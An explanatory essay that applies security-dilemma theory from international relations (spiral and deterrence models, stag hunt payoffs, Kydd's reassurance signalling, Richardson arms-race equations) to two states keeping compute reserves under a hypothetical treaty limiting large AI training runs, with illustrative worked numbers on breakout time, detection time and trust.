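# The security dilemma and worst-case planning under an AI agreement

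## The security dilemma, the spiral model and the deterrence model

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Governments with no wish to attack anyone can therefore end up in an arms race. This raises the question of whether two states that sign a treaty limiting AI development, and both mean to keep it, could still destroy it through their precautions against each other.

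The precautions at issue are hedges, which are capabilities that a state keeps or builds as insurance in case an agreement fails or a rival cheats. Under an AI agreement, the obvious hedge is a compute reserve, a stock of AI chips that a state holds back and could switch to a banned training run. How dangerous a reserve looks to other parties depends on breakout time and detection time. Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. Detection time is how long the other parties need to discover the violation. If breakout takes a year and detection takes three months, the others have nine months to respond. If breakout takes two months and detection still takes three, they discover the violation after it has succeeded. A reserve shortens its owner's breakout time whatever the owner intends to do with it.

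### How a precaution becomes a threat

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that the dilemma arises in any society where groups live side by side with no authority above them. These groups fear attack or domination, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours have to "prepare for the worst". Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the accumulation of power has no natural stopping point, even if no group wants conquest.

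The American political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory on the idea. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis 1976) covers how governments misread one another, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) covers the conditions that ease or worsen the dilemma. The 1978 article notes that a person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone except criminals, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet strong enough for that could also raid any country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies.

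When Germany started to build a powerful navy, the British saw it as an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right, because Germany did build the fleet against Britain. But the Germans also knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade would be vulnerable to the Royal Navy, and the British often overlooked this.

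Grey's blind spot is common. A government that does not understand the dilemma assumes that everyone knows its intentions are peaceful. When a rival arms in reply, the government concludes that the rival must be aggressive, since a peaceful state would have had nothing to fear. In Jervis's example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, speaking at a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, recommended a Biblical text to any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that makes this mistake also thinks that the only drawback of new arms is the money they cost, so when in doubt it arms to be safe.

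Better understanding would not remove the fear altogether, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A neighbour that sincerely accepts the present order may reject it after a change of government, and an AI agreement meant to last for decades would have to survive several changes of government on each side.

### Two models of the rival

A rival may arm out of fear, in which case reassurance should calm it, or out of ambition, which reassurance will feed. Jervis's 1976 book set out both accounts, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a memo for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, compares them.

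In the spiral model the rival is a security seeker, a state that would keep to mutual restraint if it trusted the other side to do so. Threats frighten or anger it, and it widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight. The threatening state concludes that its threats were too mild and makes stronger ones. Two sides with only minor differences can come close to war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

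The deterrence model assumes an expansionist state, one that would exploit the other side's restraint even if it were safe. Such a state takes a concession as evidence that its threats worked, and makes further demands. When the conceding state later decides to stand firm, the expansionist state no longer believes its warnings, goes too far and sets off a war that neither side planned. Under this model, a state facing such a rival should therefore be firm from the start.

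Suppose one party to an AI agreement discovers that the other holds a larger compute reserve than expected. If the other party is a security seeker, an ultimatum and a matching build-up will confirm the fear that led it to hoard chips, and it will hoard more. If it is an expansionist, a mild reply will show it that nobody will enforce the limits. Its next move may not reveal which type it is, because if it responds to firmness by adding more chips, advisers will disagree about whether the cause was a spiral or firmness that came too late.

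Interwar Europe probably saw both errors. France wanted a very high level of security after 1918 and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, which Jervis suggests may have caused needless hostility during the 1920s. The British, who had concluded that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe".

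The memo from MIT OpenCourseWare gives some conditions that help a government tell whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because that state is only probing to find out whether anyone has noticed. It is riskier against an aggressor that doesn't see itself as one. Concessions are more likely to look like weakness when the other state is strong or knows its claims are illegitimate. They are also riskier when they increase the rival's power to take more. Conceding computing power plausibly does this, since a state could use a lead in AI to extend that lead, and this favours the deterrence model.

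In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Charles Glaser (1992) objected that the two models leave out cases. He separated two motives that the word "expansionist" tends to blur, insecurity and greed, and defined greed as an interest in expansion beyond what safety requires. A state can have either motive, both or neither. The spiral model covers the insecure state that is not greedy, and the deterrence model covers the greedy state that feels secure. Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser thought was the most important omission. Such a state will expand where it can, so it needs to be deterred, but a defender that acquires the means to attack will give it a further reason to expand.

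Glaser therefore leaned towards strategies that block a rival without threatening it, though he allowed that offensive forces sometimes do no harm. He also observed that a government that cannot tell whether the spiral or the deterrence model applies may reach the same policy as one facing a rival that is both greedy and insecure. This is useful because governments are usually uncertain which model applies. For the parties to an AI agreement, this reasoning would favour hedges that help a victim of cheating recover over hedges that bring their owner closer to a banned AI model, to the extent that the two differ.

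Glaser also pointed out that deterrence itself, preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with punishment, requires few assumptions about the rival. The deterrence model adds five: that the rival is highly expansionist, that the two sides have few interests in common, that the rival understands the defender to be peaceful, that it interprets concessions as weakness, and that backing down on one issue damages credibility on all the others. Someone can reject several of these and still believe in deterring cheats. He also thought that a policy may work through the rival's internal politics, by strengthening one faction against another, without changing anyone's mind.

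Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, addressed a different weakness, which was how a spiral could start between governments that make no mistakes. Jervis had noted that states often cannot infer motives from weapons and therefore assume the worst. Glaser called that step logically flawed, because a build-up that carries no information about motive should not change a rival's estimate of it. A rational spiral therefore requires the build-up to be evidence of motive. It can be if the rival thinks the other state may already have felt safe, since a state that felt safe would have had only greedy reasons to build. How much a hedge should change the rival's estimate therefore depends on probabilities.

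Lecture notes from 2018 on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, and treat spirals caused by security competition as a separate, tragic kind. Better information should correct a misperception, but two governments that see each other's forces accurately may still have grounds for fear.

### The payoffs and the trust threshold

Jervis expressed the problem in two games. One is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. The table below puts an AI agreement in this form, with A's payoff first in each cell. The ranking of the outcomes comes from Jervis's stag hunt, but the numbers are illustrative.

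| | B honours the agreement | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours the agreement** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will honour the agreement. A's expected payoffs are:

- from honouring: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Honouring the agreement and racing have equal expected payoffs when 4*p* = *p* + 2, so *p* = 2/3. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will honour the agreement at which honouring it is at least as good as racing. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent does better to keep the agreement, by 2.8 to 2.7. At 60 per cent it does better to race, by 2.6 to 2.4, although mutual restraint is the outcome it wants most. B makes the same calculation about A, so A can have reason to race merely because it suspects that B does not quite trust it.

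The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one payoff. Racing while the other side honours the agreement now yields 5 instead of 3, which is more than the 4 each side gets when both comply. Racing therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, 5 against 4 if the rival complies and 2 against 0 if it does not, so trust cannot secure cooperation in a single play of the game. Jervis adds that when the players expect to meet indefinitely, the game comes to resemble the stag hunt again, because cheating today forfeits cooperation later.

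Glaser noted in 1997 that a pure security seeker facing a greedy state may come to value gains for the safety they bring, which gives it the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the contest over advanced AI is a stag hunt depends in part on what each government believes about the other and on what it thinks a lone winner would gain.

In general, the trust threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a state loses by keeping the agreement instead of racing when its rival races, and *G* is what it gains by keeping the agreement instead of racing when its rival keeps it too. In the table, *L* is 2 and *G* is 1, so the threshold is 2/3. If the payoff for a betrayed party falls from 0 to −4, *L* becomes 6 and the threshold rises to 6/7, about 86 per cent. If that payoff improves from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to one half.

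Jervis held that this fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can withstand a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does before acting. He cites the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about *L*. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet bomb first meant near-certain catastrophe.

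If detection comes well before breakout, the betrayed party can start its own run before the cheater has finished, so it loses less. Jervis makes a similar case for inspection, and for breaking one large bargain into many small ones so that no single betrayal does much harm. He warns, though, that even perfect inspection cannot show what a rival will want in ten years. A compute reserve also reduces its owner's loss from a betrayal, but the owner could use the same chips to make the rival's loss worse.

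Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous thing a rival could be doing, however unlikely it is. In its strict form, it sets *p*, the probability that the rival honours the agreement, to zero. Honouring the agreement then gives 0 and racing gives 2, so the planner races. Raising the reward for mutual restraint from 4 to 400 makes no difference, because the planner still multiplies it by zero. Two governments that plan this way will wreck any agreement with these payoffs, even if neither would have cheated first.

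Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum from 1903 that illustrates this reasoning. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Building alone would give Britain a "defensive" advantage or Russia an "offensive" one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off, so on balance he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

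A worst-case planner races unless a two-sided race would be worse for it than being cheated. In that case the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken, and a player who expects the other to defect does better to give way. A government convinced that an unrestrained AI race would end in disaster for both sides would keep the agreement even if it were certain that its rival would cheat (*p* = 0). A rival that knew this could exploit it by cheating.

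### Offence, defence and the difference between them

The severity of the dilemma varies across times and places, and Jervis's 1978 article explains the differences with two variables. The offence-defence balance is how much easier it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. Distinguishability is whether outsiders can tell a defensive or civilian capability from an offensive one.

The offence-defence balance has two parts. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces. If it takes fifty cents, a state answers a rival's extra 100 million dollars with 50 million, the rival answers that with 25 million, and the total approaches 200 million. If it takes a dollar fifty, each reply is larger than the last. The second is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. If it does, a crisis can turn into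 a war that neither side wanted.

Beliefs about the offence-defence balance can do as much damage as the balance itself. Bismarck's short and profitable wars had persuaded European statesmen that attackers win, and in 1914 they rushed to attack. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the powers had known this in advance, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead, which would not have frightened the others.

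When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the security dilemma nearly disappears. States that want only security can recognise one another by what they buy. They get warning of an attack, since an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. They can also agree to ban offensive weapons. But the line is hard to draw. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Jervis concedes that no simple definition works, but he thinks many cases are clear, such as fixed fortifications.

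Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers have to arm and act like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it. | The dilemma persists, but both sides can be fairly safe. Example: most periods of history, with forts that needed mobile armies to support them. |
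| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and rivals have to watch each other. Example: a hypothetical world of missile submarines that both sides can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that neither side can find. |

A compute reserve seems to belong in the upper row, since chips that run commercial services could also train a banned model, and observers can learn little about an owner's plans from a warehouse of idle chips. The column is harder to assign because it depends on whether a lead of some months in AI would let a state overpower its rivals before they caught up, and nobody has good evidence on this.

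Some scholars dispute this scheme. In the conventional view, an offensive advantage makes war more likely because attacks succeed more often and frightened states want to strike first. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, questions whether an offensive advantage must always make outcomes worse. Glaser's 1997 article cites work by James Fearon, who found that the frequency of war over broad historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the scheme more broadly, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If Rosato is right, even clever treaty design can do rather little.

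### Is it rational to assume the worst?

Rosato belongs to the tradition of structural realism, which explains how states behave by the absence of any authority above them. Its bleakest version is John Mearsheimer's offensive realism, in which great powers look for chances to gain at one another's expense because nothing else will keep them safe. Mearsheimer argues that other states' intentions are "impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty", and that a state that is benign one day may be malign the next. On this view, a prudent government prepares for what its rival could do.

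The most direct challenge to this came from within realism. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) divided realists by whether they think states respond to the mere possibility of conflict or to its probability. Neorealists, among whom he counted Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz, took the first position. Brooks called the second "postclassical realism". In this view, states still care about power and rely on themselves, but they weigh how likely an attack is and will accept a little military risk for a large enough economic gain.

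Brooks identified three reasons neorealists give for worst-case planning: war can mean mass killing or the end of the state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, now or later, and only a state's own preparations reliably protect it. He accepted that these things are often true, but argued that they do not compel a rational state under anarchy to plan for the worst, because preparations are expensive and a sensible government might economise on them when an attack is unlikely. In Brooks's reading, the neorealists had added an assumption that states are highly fearful, and most of the theory's explanatory power came from it. He left open whether this assumption describes real governments well.

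A state that plans for possible threats rather than probable ones puts immediate military readiness ahead of long-term growth whenever they conflict, as North Korea has done since 1945. A state that plans for probable threats may put growth first. Brooks gives Britain in the mid-1930s as an example, which shows that this policy can be dangerous too.

In the payoff table, the disagreement is about the value of *p*. Mearsheimer's point about uncertainty shows that *p* is less than 1. Strict worst-case planning requires the far stronger claim that *p* is 0. An agreement could work only if *p* is somewhere between 0 and 1. The severity of defeat does not justify setting *p* to 0, because the table already includes it in the payoff for a betrayed party, and a planner who also lowers *p* for that reason counts it twice. Glaser's 1997 article reaches a compatible conclusion, that states should not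 assume the worst under uncertainty because doing so can support policies that are too competitive and provocative.

Offensive realists can reply that if defeat would be bad enough, say −94 instead of 0, the trust threshold rises to 96/97, or about 99 per cent, and hardly any government trusts a rival that much. Planning by probability then leads to the same decisions as planning by possibility. Randall Schweller objects that where a greedy state exists there is only an ordinary threat, not a security dilemma, an argument Glaser reports and rejects. Both replies depend on facts about the case, such as how much a betrayed state would lose and whether its rival is expansionist. Under an AI agreement, the size of that loss depends heavily on whether the other parties would discover a violation early enough to respond.

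## Two states that mean to comply, each with a compute reserve: a worked example

How early the other parties need to discover a violation depends on how many chips the violator holds. Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to carry out any training run of 10²⁷ FLOP or more (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers). Both are security seekers and mean to comply, but each keeps a reserve of chips in case the other cheats. The numbers in this example are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and they do not describe any real chip, model or government.

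### How long a breakout takes

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reserve of 100,000 chips would need about 289 days to finish the banned run, and a reserve of 500,000 would need about 58. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies take 90 days to discover such a run. If B cheats, A would discover a run on 100,000 chips about 199 days before it finished, but a run on 500,000 chips about 32 days after B had its model.

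A will probably want enough chips to catch up. To finish on the same day as B, it has to do the same amount of computing in the time left after detection. The table assumes that A starts its own run as soon as it detects B's.

| B's reserve | B's breakout time | Time left after detection | Reserve A needs to finish level with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 289 days | 199 days | 145,000 chips |
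| 200,000 chips | 145 days | 55 days | 529,000 chips |
| 300,000 chips | 96 days | 6 days | 4.5 million chips |
| 500,000 chips | 58 days | none | no reserve is large enough |

If B's reserve exceeds about 321,500 chips, B can break out in less than 90 days, and A cannot finish in time however many chips it owns. A planner who fears that detection might take 120 days would put the limit at about 241,000. Below the limit, A needs more chips than B to finish at the same time, and B can make the same calculation about A.

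Nuclear inspectors can use a similar calculation to decide how often to visit a country. They work out how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, doubt that AI inspectors could do the same yet, because computations leave no physical traces, there is no mature science of predicting improvements in AI, and the relationship between training compute and performance is not well understood. In the example, if a better training method let B reach the forbidden capability with a third of the computing, its 100,000 chips would need only 96 days, and A could miss the change even if it counted B's chips correctly every month.

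### What A learns from B's reserve

Suppose A starts with a trust of 0.70, meaning that it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is a security seeker and a 30 per cent chance that B is an expansionist. This is above the threshold of 2/3 from the payoff table, so A keeps the agreement. Then A discovers that B has a reserve. A believes that an expansionist would build one with probability 0.9, and that a security seeker would build one with probability 0.6, as insurance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives A's new trust:

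(0.70 × 0.6) / (0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

This is below the threshold. Keeping the agreement is now worth 2.43 to A and racing is worth 2.61, so A races. But B is a security seeker and has only kept a reserve, as most security seekers do. If B has the same beliefs about A and finds A's reserve, B races too, and neither state has made an error of reasoning.

Trust falls because security seekers build reserves with probability 0.6, while the other type builds them with probability 0.9. If both types built reserves equally often, say with probability 0.9, trust would stay at 0.63/0.90 = 0.70, and A would learn nothing from seeing a reserve. With the other type still at 0.9, trust would stay above the threshold if security seekers built reserves with probability 0.78 or more.

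If A had looked and found no reserve, its trust would have risen to 0.90. A expects to find a reserve 69 per cent of the time, and the two possible levels of trust, weighted by their likelihood, average to the 0.70 it started with. Looking therefore leaves trust unchanged on average, but lowers it for security seekers that hold reserves.

The rules of an agreement affect how much a reserve reveals about the state holding it. If every party may hold a reserve of a certain size and nearly all of them do, finding one reveals little. Under a ban on reserves, perhaps 5 per cent of security seekers and half of expansionists would hold one anyway. Finding a reserve would then cut A's trust from 0.70 to 0.19, and finding none would raise it to 0.82. A ban therefore gives A better information, but A would probably mistake a security seeker that broke the ban out of fear for an expansionist.

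A's own reserve matters too. If it reduced the harm from a betrayal so much that the threshold fell to one half, a trust of 0.61 would be enough. A threshold that low is plausible with 100,000 chips on each side, since A would have 199 days' notice and would finish 90 days behind B. With 500,000 on each side, A would learn of the betrayal only after B had finished, so its reserve would probably help much less. The agreement could therefore survive if both reserves were modest, even though it would collapse if both were large.

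The probability that B is a security seeker is 0.61, but a security seeker will also race if it is frightened enough. The probability that B will comply is therefore at most 0.61.

### Kydd on rational spirals and reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd included this kind of fear in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), which models an arms race between two states that are unsure of each other's greed and fears. Each state gathers some private intelligence about its rival, so some security seekers start out trusting and others fearful. Both states then decide whether to build arms and whether to attack. In the equilibrium that looks like a spiral, fearful security seekers build, and trusting ones show that they are security seekers by not building. A rival that sees a build-up is then right to become more suspicious, even though the builder may only be afraid. Kydd concluded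 that escalation rationally provokes fear, without any psychological bias. He also found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from racing and war, are especially likely to refrain from building to signal that they are benign.

This suggests that the 0.6 in the example could arise because only some security seekers are frightened enough to hedge, while expansionists nearly always want the chips.

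If a build-up can lower trust, restraint should be able to raise it, provided an expansionist state would not show the same restraint to deceive. Kydd noted that a concession with no military value is cheap talk (a message the sender risks nothing by sending), which an aggressor would copy, while a very risky one is too dangerous for any state. A reassuring concession has to carry "some middling value of risk". Kydd (2000) stated the general condition in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, where trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

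Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states play the same game twice, and the first round is a smaller or larger version of the second. A benign state values mutual cooperation at 2, cheating a cooperative rival at 1, mutual defection at 0, and being cheated at −1. A hostile state values cheating at 2 and mutual cooperation at 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. For A and B, the first round might be jointly scrapping part of each reserve, and the second might be the agreement as a whole.

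Suppose each side's trust is 1/3. If the first round's stakes are less than two-thirds of the second's, a hostile state does better by cooperating first and cheating later, so its cooperation proves little. If they are more than twice the second's, a benign state will not risk cooperating. Between those limits, benign states cooperate and hostile states cheat at once, so each side learns the other's type before the second round. For any trust *t* below one half, the limits are 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, which is why Kydd could claim in a 2005 book that genuine security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at the start.

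The range does become narrow, though. At a trust of 0.10, the first round has to be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of the second, and two governments would be unlikely to agree on stakes that precise. The result also depends on Kydd's condition about risk. If cheating is worth 3 to the hostile state instead of 2, then at a trust of 0.10 it will bluff at any stakes up to about 0.27. A benign state will make concessions only at stakes up to 0.25, so no concession can distinguish the two. A government that expected a lone lead in advanced AI to bring it lasting dominance would have payoffs closer to these.

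Yoder and Haynes also tested the model in a laboratory. They paired 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and told each player their own type and the odds that the other player was benign, which were 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The best outcome in the second round paid one dollar, and the first round was worth between a fifth of the second and twice as much. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes. Benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth double.

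But players cooperated far less than predicted. With the lowest initial trust, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes, where the model predicted that at least one value would bring them together. Low initial trust also made reassurance harder, which Kydd had said it would not. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is hard to blame on the set-up. Students playing for a few dollars at most in each game may well be more careless or less frightened than a cabinet. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that A and B would need a clearer gesture than the arithmetic suggests.

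### When one side misreads the other

A may also get its facts wrong, for example by mistaking B's commercial data centre for a banned run. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) adds this possibility to the security dilemma. In its model, one state moves first, the other sees the move, and with some probability a peaceful move looks hostile. Expansionist states always race, and the other state never mistakes racing for restraint.

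Suppose the chance of misreading is 10 per cent and the starting trust is again 0.70. If A complies but B thinks it has seen A racing, B's trust in A falls to 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19. B then races, even though it knows its information is sometimes wrong.

Moving in turn also has an advantage. If the first state shows restraint and the other side sees this correctly, the other side will probably show restraint too, whereas if the first state races, the other is sure to race. With the payoffs in the earlier table and a 10 per cent chance of misreading, the first mover should comply if its trust is at least 0.56, instead of 0.67. A, with its trust at 0.61, would therefore still comply if it could go first. The advantage disappears if the chance of misreading is 25 per cent or more.

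When the game repeats, the outcome depends on who knows about the mistakes. If both sides can see how each move was read, two security seekers eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If only the side that misread the move knows what it saw, they may be trapped in conflict permanently. Suppose B wrongly concludes that A has raced, and races at its next turn. A does not know about B's mistake, so it takes B's racing as evidence about B's character. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this trap has a positive probability whenever misreadings are sufficiently rare, which goes against Kydd's view that spirals between security seekers should make up only a small share of conflicts as information improves. The governments in their model care only about the present round, while real governments also care about the future, so the trap is probably easier to escape than the model suggests.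 Even so, the result would be an argument for A and B to use inspectors who give both capitals the same report, including any mistakes.

### Reserves that answer reserves

So far A and B have had reserves of a fixed size. In practice each would decide how many chips to hold after guessing how many the other has. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker who also worked on the mathematics of weather, described arms races of this kind with two equations:

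d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the armaments of two nations, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly fatigue and expense restrain each nation. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which lead a nation to arm even if its rival has no arms. Armaments settle at some level if *kl* is smaller than *ab*, and grow without limit if *kl* is larger and both nations have grievances.

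Suppose A and B each want 20,000 chips, plus 0.8 chips for every chip the other might hold. Each plans for the worst case by multiplying the other's true reserve by an overestimate factor *f*. The reserves stop changing when each equals 20,000 plus 0.8*f* times the other, at which point each is 20,000/(1 − 0.8*f*) chips. In the table, both states start with no reserve, and in each round both adjust to the other's reserve from the round before.

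| Overestimate factor | Reserve after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Final reserve | Breakout time at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,000 | 89,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 289 days |
| 1.2 | 92,000 | 168,000 | 279,000 | 500,000 | 58 days |
| 1.5 | 149,000 | 519,000 | 3.7 million | no limit | keeps falling |

An exaggeration of 20 per cent makes the final reserves five times as large, because each side reacts to a reserve that the other side's exaggeration has already increased. At about 17 per cent, the reserves settle near 321,500 chips, the level at which a breakout is as quick as detection. Above 25 per cent, they never settle. The three cases look much alike in the early rounds, so A and B could be well on the way to reserves that make a breakout quicker than detection before anyone noticed.

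Accurate estimates on one side are not enough to keep the reserves small. If A estimates B's reserve correctly but B overestimates A's by a factor of 1.5, the reserves settle at 900,000 chips for A and 1.1 million for B. Weaker reactions on both sides help more. If each side adds 0.5 chips for each suspected chip instead of 0.8, the reserves settle at 80,000 each even when both overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Halving the basic 20,000 would halve the final reserves where they settle, but with the 0.8 response it would not stop the growth when both sides overestimate by a factor of 1.5.

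The figure of 0.8 is also generous. In the first table, a state needed 145,000 chips to finish at the same time as a cheat with 100,000. If both states insist on being able to do this, B answers 145,000 with about 265,000, and A answers that with about 1.5 million. Each reply takes another 90 days off the breakout time, which falls from 289 days to 199, then 109, then 19, when no further reply is possible. The rule of always being able to catch up is enough to cause this escalation, even if neither state overestimates anything.

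The nations in Richardson's model react automatically, without considering that their next purchase will prompt a response. Attempts to fit his equations to real conflicts have also been disappointing, so the table should not be read as a forecast. It does show how sensitive the outcome can be to a modest bias in the estimates.

### How small doubts spread

Two results in game theory suggest that governments that think ahead may not do better than those in Richardson's model. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two countries decide simultaneously whether to arm, and each has a cost of arming that only it knows. A country that arms alone gains an advantage, and one that stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a loss. Countries whose cost is lower than the advantage will arm whatever the other does. All the others would prefer that neither country armed.

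Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the advantage is 0.5 and the loss is 12. Only 5 per cent of possible governments are then committed to arming. But a government that sees a 5 per cent chance of facing one of them will arm if its own cost is below 1.075 (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12), which brings the share that arms to 11 per cent. Governments that expect 11 per cent to arm have a higher cut-off again, so the share rises to 17 per cent, then 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100, although 95 per cent of governments wanted mutual restraint.

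This happens whenever the distribution of costs meets Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition: for every cost *c*, the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, multiplied by the loss, is at least *c*. Evenly spread costs meet it, but a distribution with few low costs may not. If the share of governments with a cost below *c* is (*c*/10)², and the advantage rises to 2.24 so that 5 per cent are again committed to arming, the arming stops spreading at about 11 per cent. A race by everybody is still possible, but it is no longer the only outcome.

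The result also needs several other assumptions. Governments must differ by small degrees, so that fear can spread from each type to the next. Kydd's 1997 model has only greedy states and security seekers, and in it a few greedy states give the others no reason to arm. The example of A and B also has only two types, which makes it more hopeful than a model in which governments differ by degrees, as real ones probably do. The uncertainty about costs must also be large and mutual, and the two countries' costs must be independent of each other. If everyone knew one country's costs, the fear would not start to spread, so A might protect the agreement by making its own reluctance to race very plain, even if B stayed secretive.

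Baliga and Sjöström then let the countries talk before they choose. They treat an arms control treaty that no authority can enforce as cheap talk. Such talk would seem useless, because every government wants its rival to disarm and will say whatever brings that about. A scheme in which tough governments say "Hawk" and mild ones say "Dove" would fail for this reason, and the race would go ahead.

Baliga and Sjöström found an arrangement that cuts the probability of a race from one to almost zero when governments committed to arming are rare enough. The toughest governments, including the committed ones, say "Dove" because they want an unarmed victim. Governments with high costs of arming say "Dove" and mean it. The fairly tough ones in between say "Hawk", because they care most about doing the same as their rival. If both say "Hawk", both hold back, since neither is committed to arming. If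 one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", the peaceful majority hold back. Because the fairly tough governments are no longer among the Doves, fear doesn't spread through them from the toughest governments to the peaceful ones. Occasionally a peaceful government trusts a tough one and suffers for it. Baliga and Sjöström compare the toughest type to Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's without meaning to keep to it.

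Slight doubt about the offence-defence balance can be enough to prevent cooperation, even if each government is certain that the other is trustworthy. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modelled two governments in a game that is a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt otherwise. Each government receives its own reading of the balance, with a small error. They proved that, under their assumptions, neither government ever cooperates, no matter how accurate the readings are or how favourable to cooperation.

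For A and B, the balance might depend on whether a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. If A's experts are sure that it would be, A races. If their reading is only a little better, A still races because it worries that B's experts have a worse one. With a better reading still, A stops worrying about B's reading but worries that B is worried about A's. To cooperate, A has to be at least two-thirds sure at every step of this chain that B will cooperate, because 2/3 is the threshold in the payoff table. Each further step raises the reading that A needs by a third of the margin of error, and the chain has no end, so no reading is ever good enough. No cabinet reasons like this, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about one another's perceptions.

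The proof depends on the threshold. If the threshold is below one half, the readings A needs fall with each step instead of rising, and cooperation can survive. In the payoff table, this would require a betrayed state to get more than 1 instead of 0. A reserve that let the victim of cheating recover most of its position could therefore save the agreement here, as it could after A's trust fell to 0.61.

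Talk helps much less in this setting. If only one government can speak, no finite list of messages changes the outcome. Acharya and Ramsay also proved that talk fails when both can speak and each has two messages, but only if cooperating with a cooperative rival is just slightly better than cheating it. Their proof covers only differences below 2/7, and the difference in the payoff table is 1, so the question is open for A and B. They explain that Baliga and Sjöström got a different result because governments in that model differ in their private costs, which give some a reason to say "Hawk" and others a reason to say "Dove". When governments differ in their doubts about a shared technology, every government, whatever it plans to do, wants the other side to hold back and says so.

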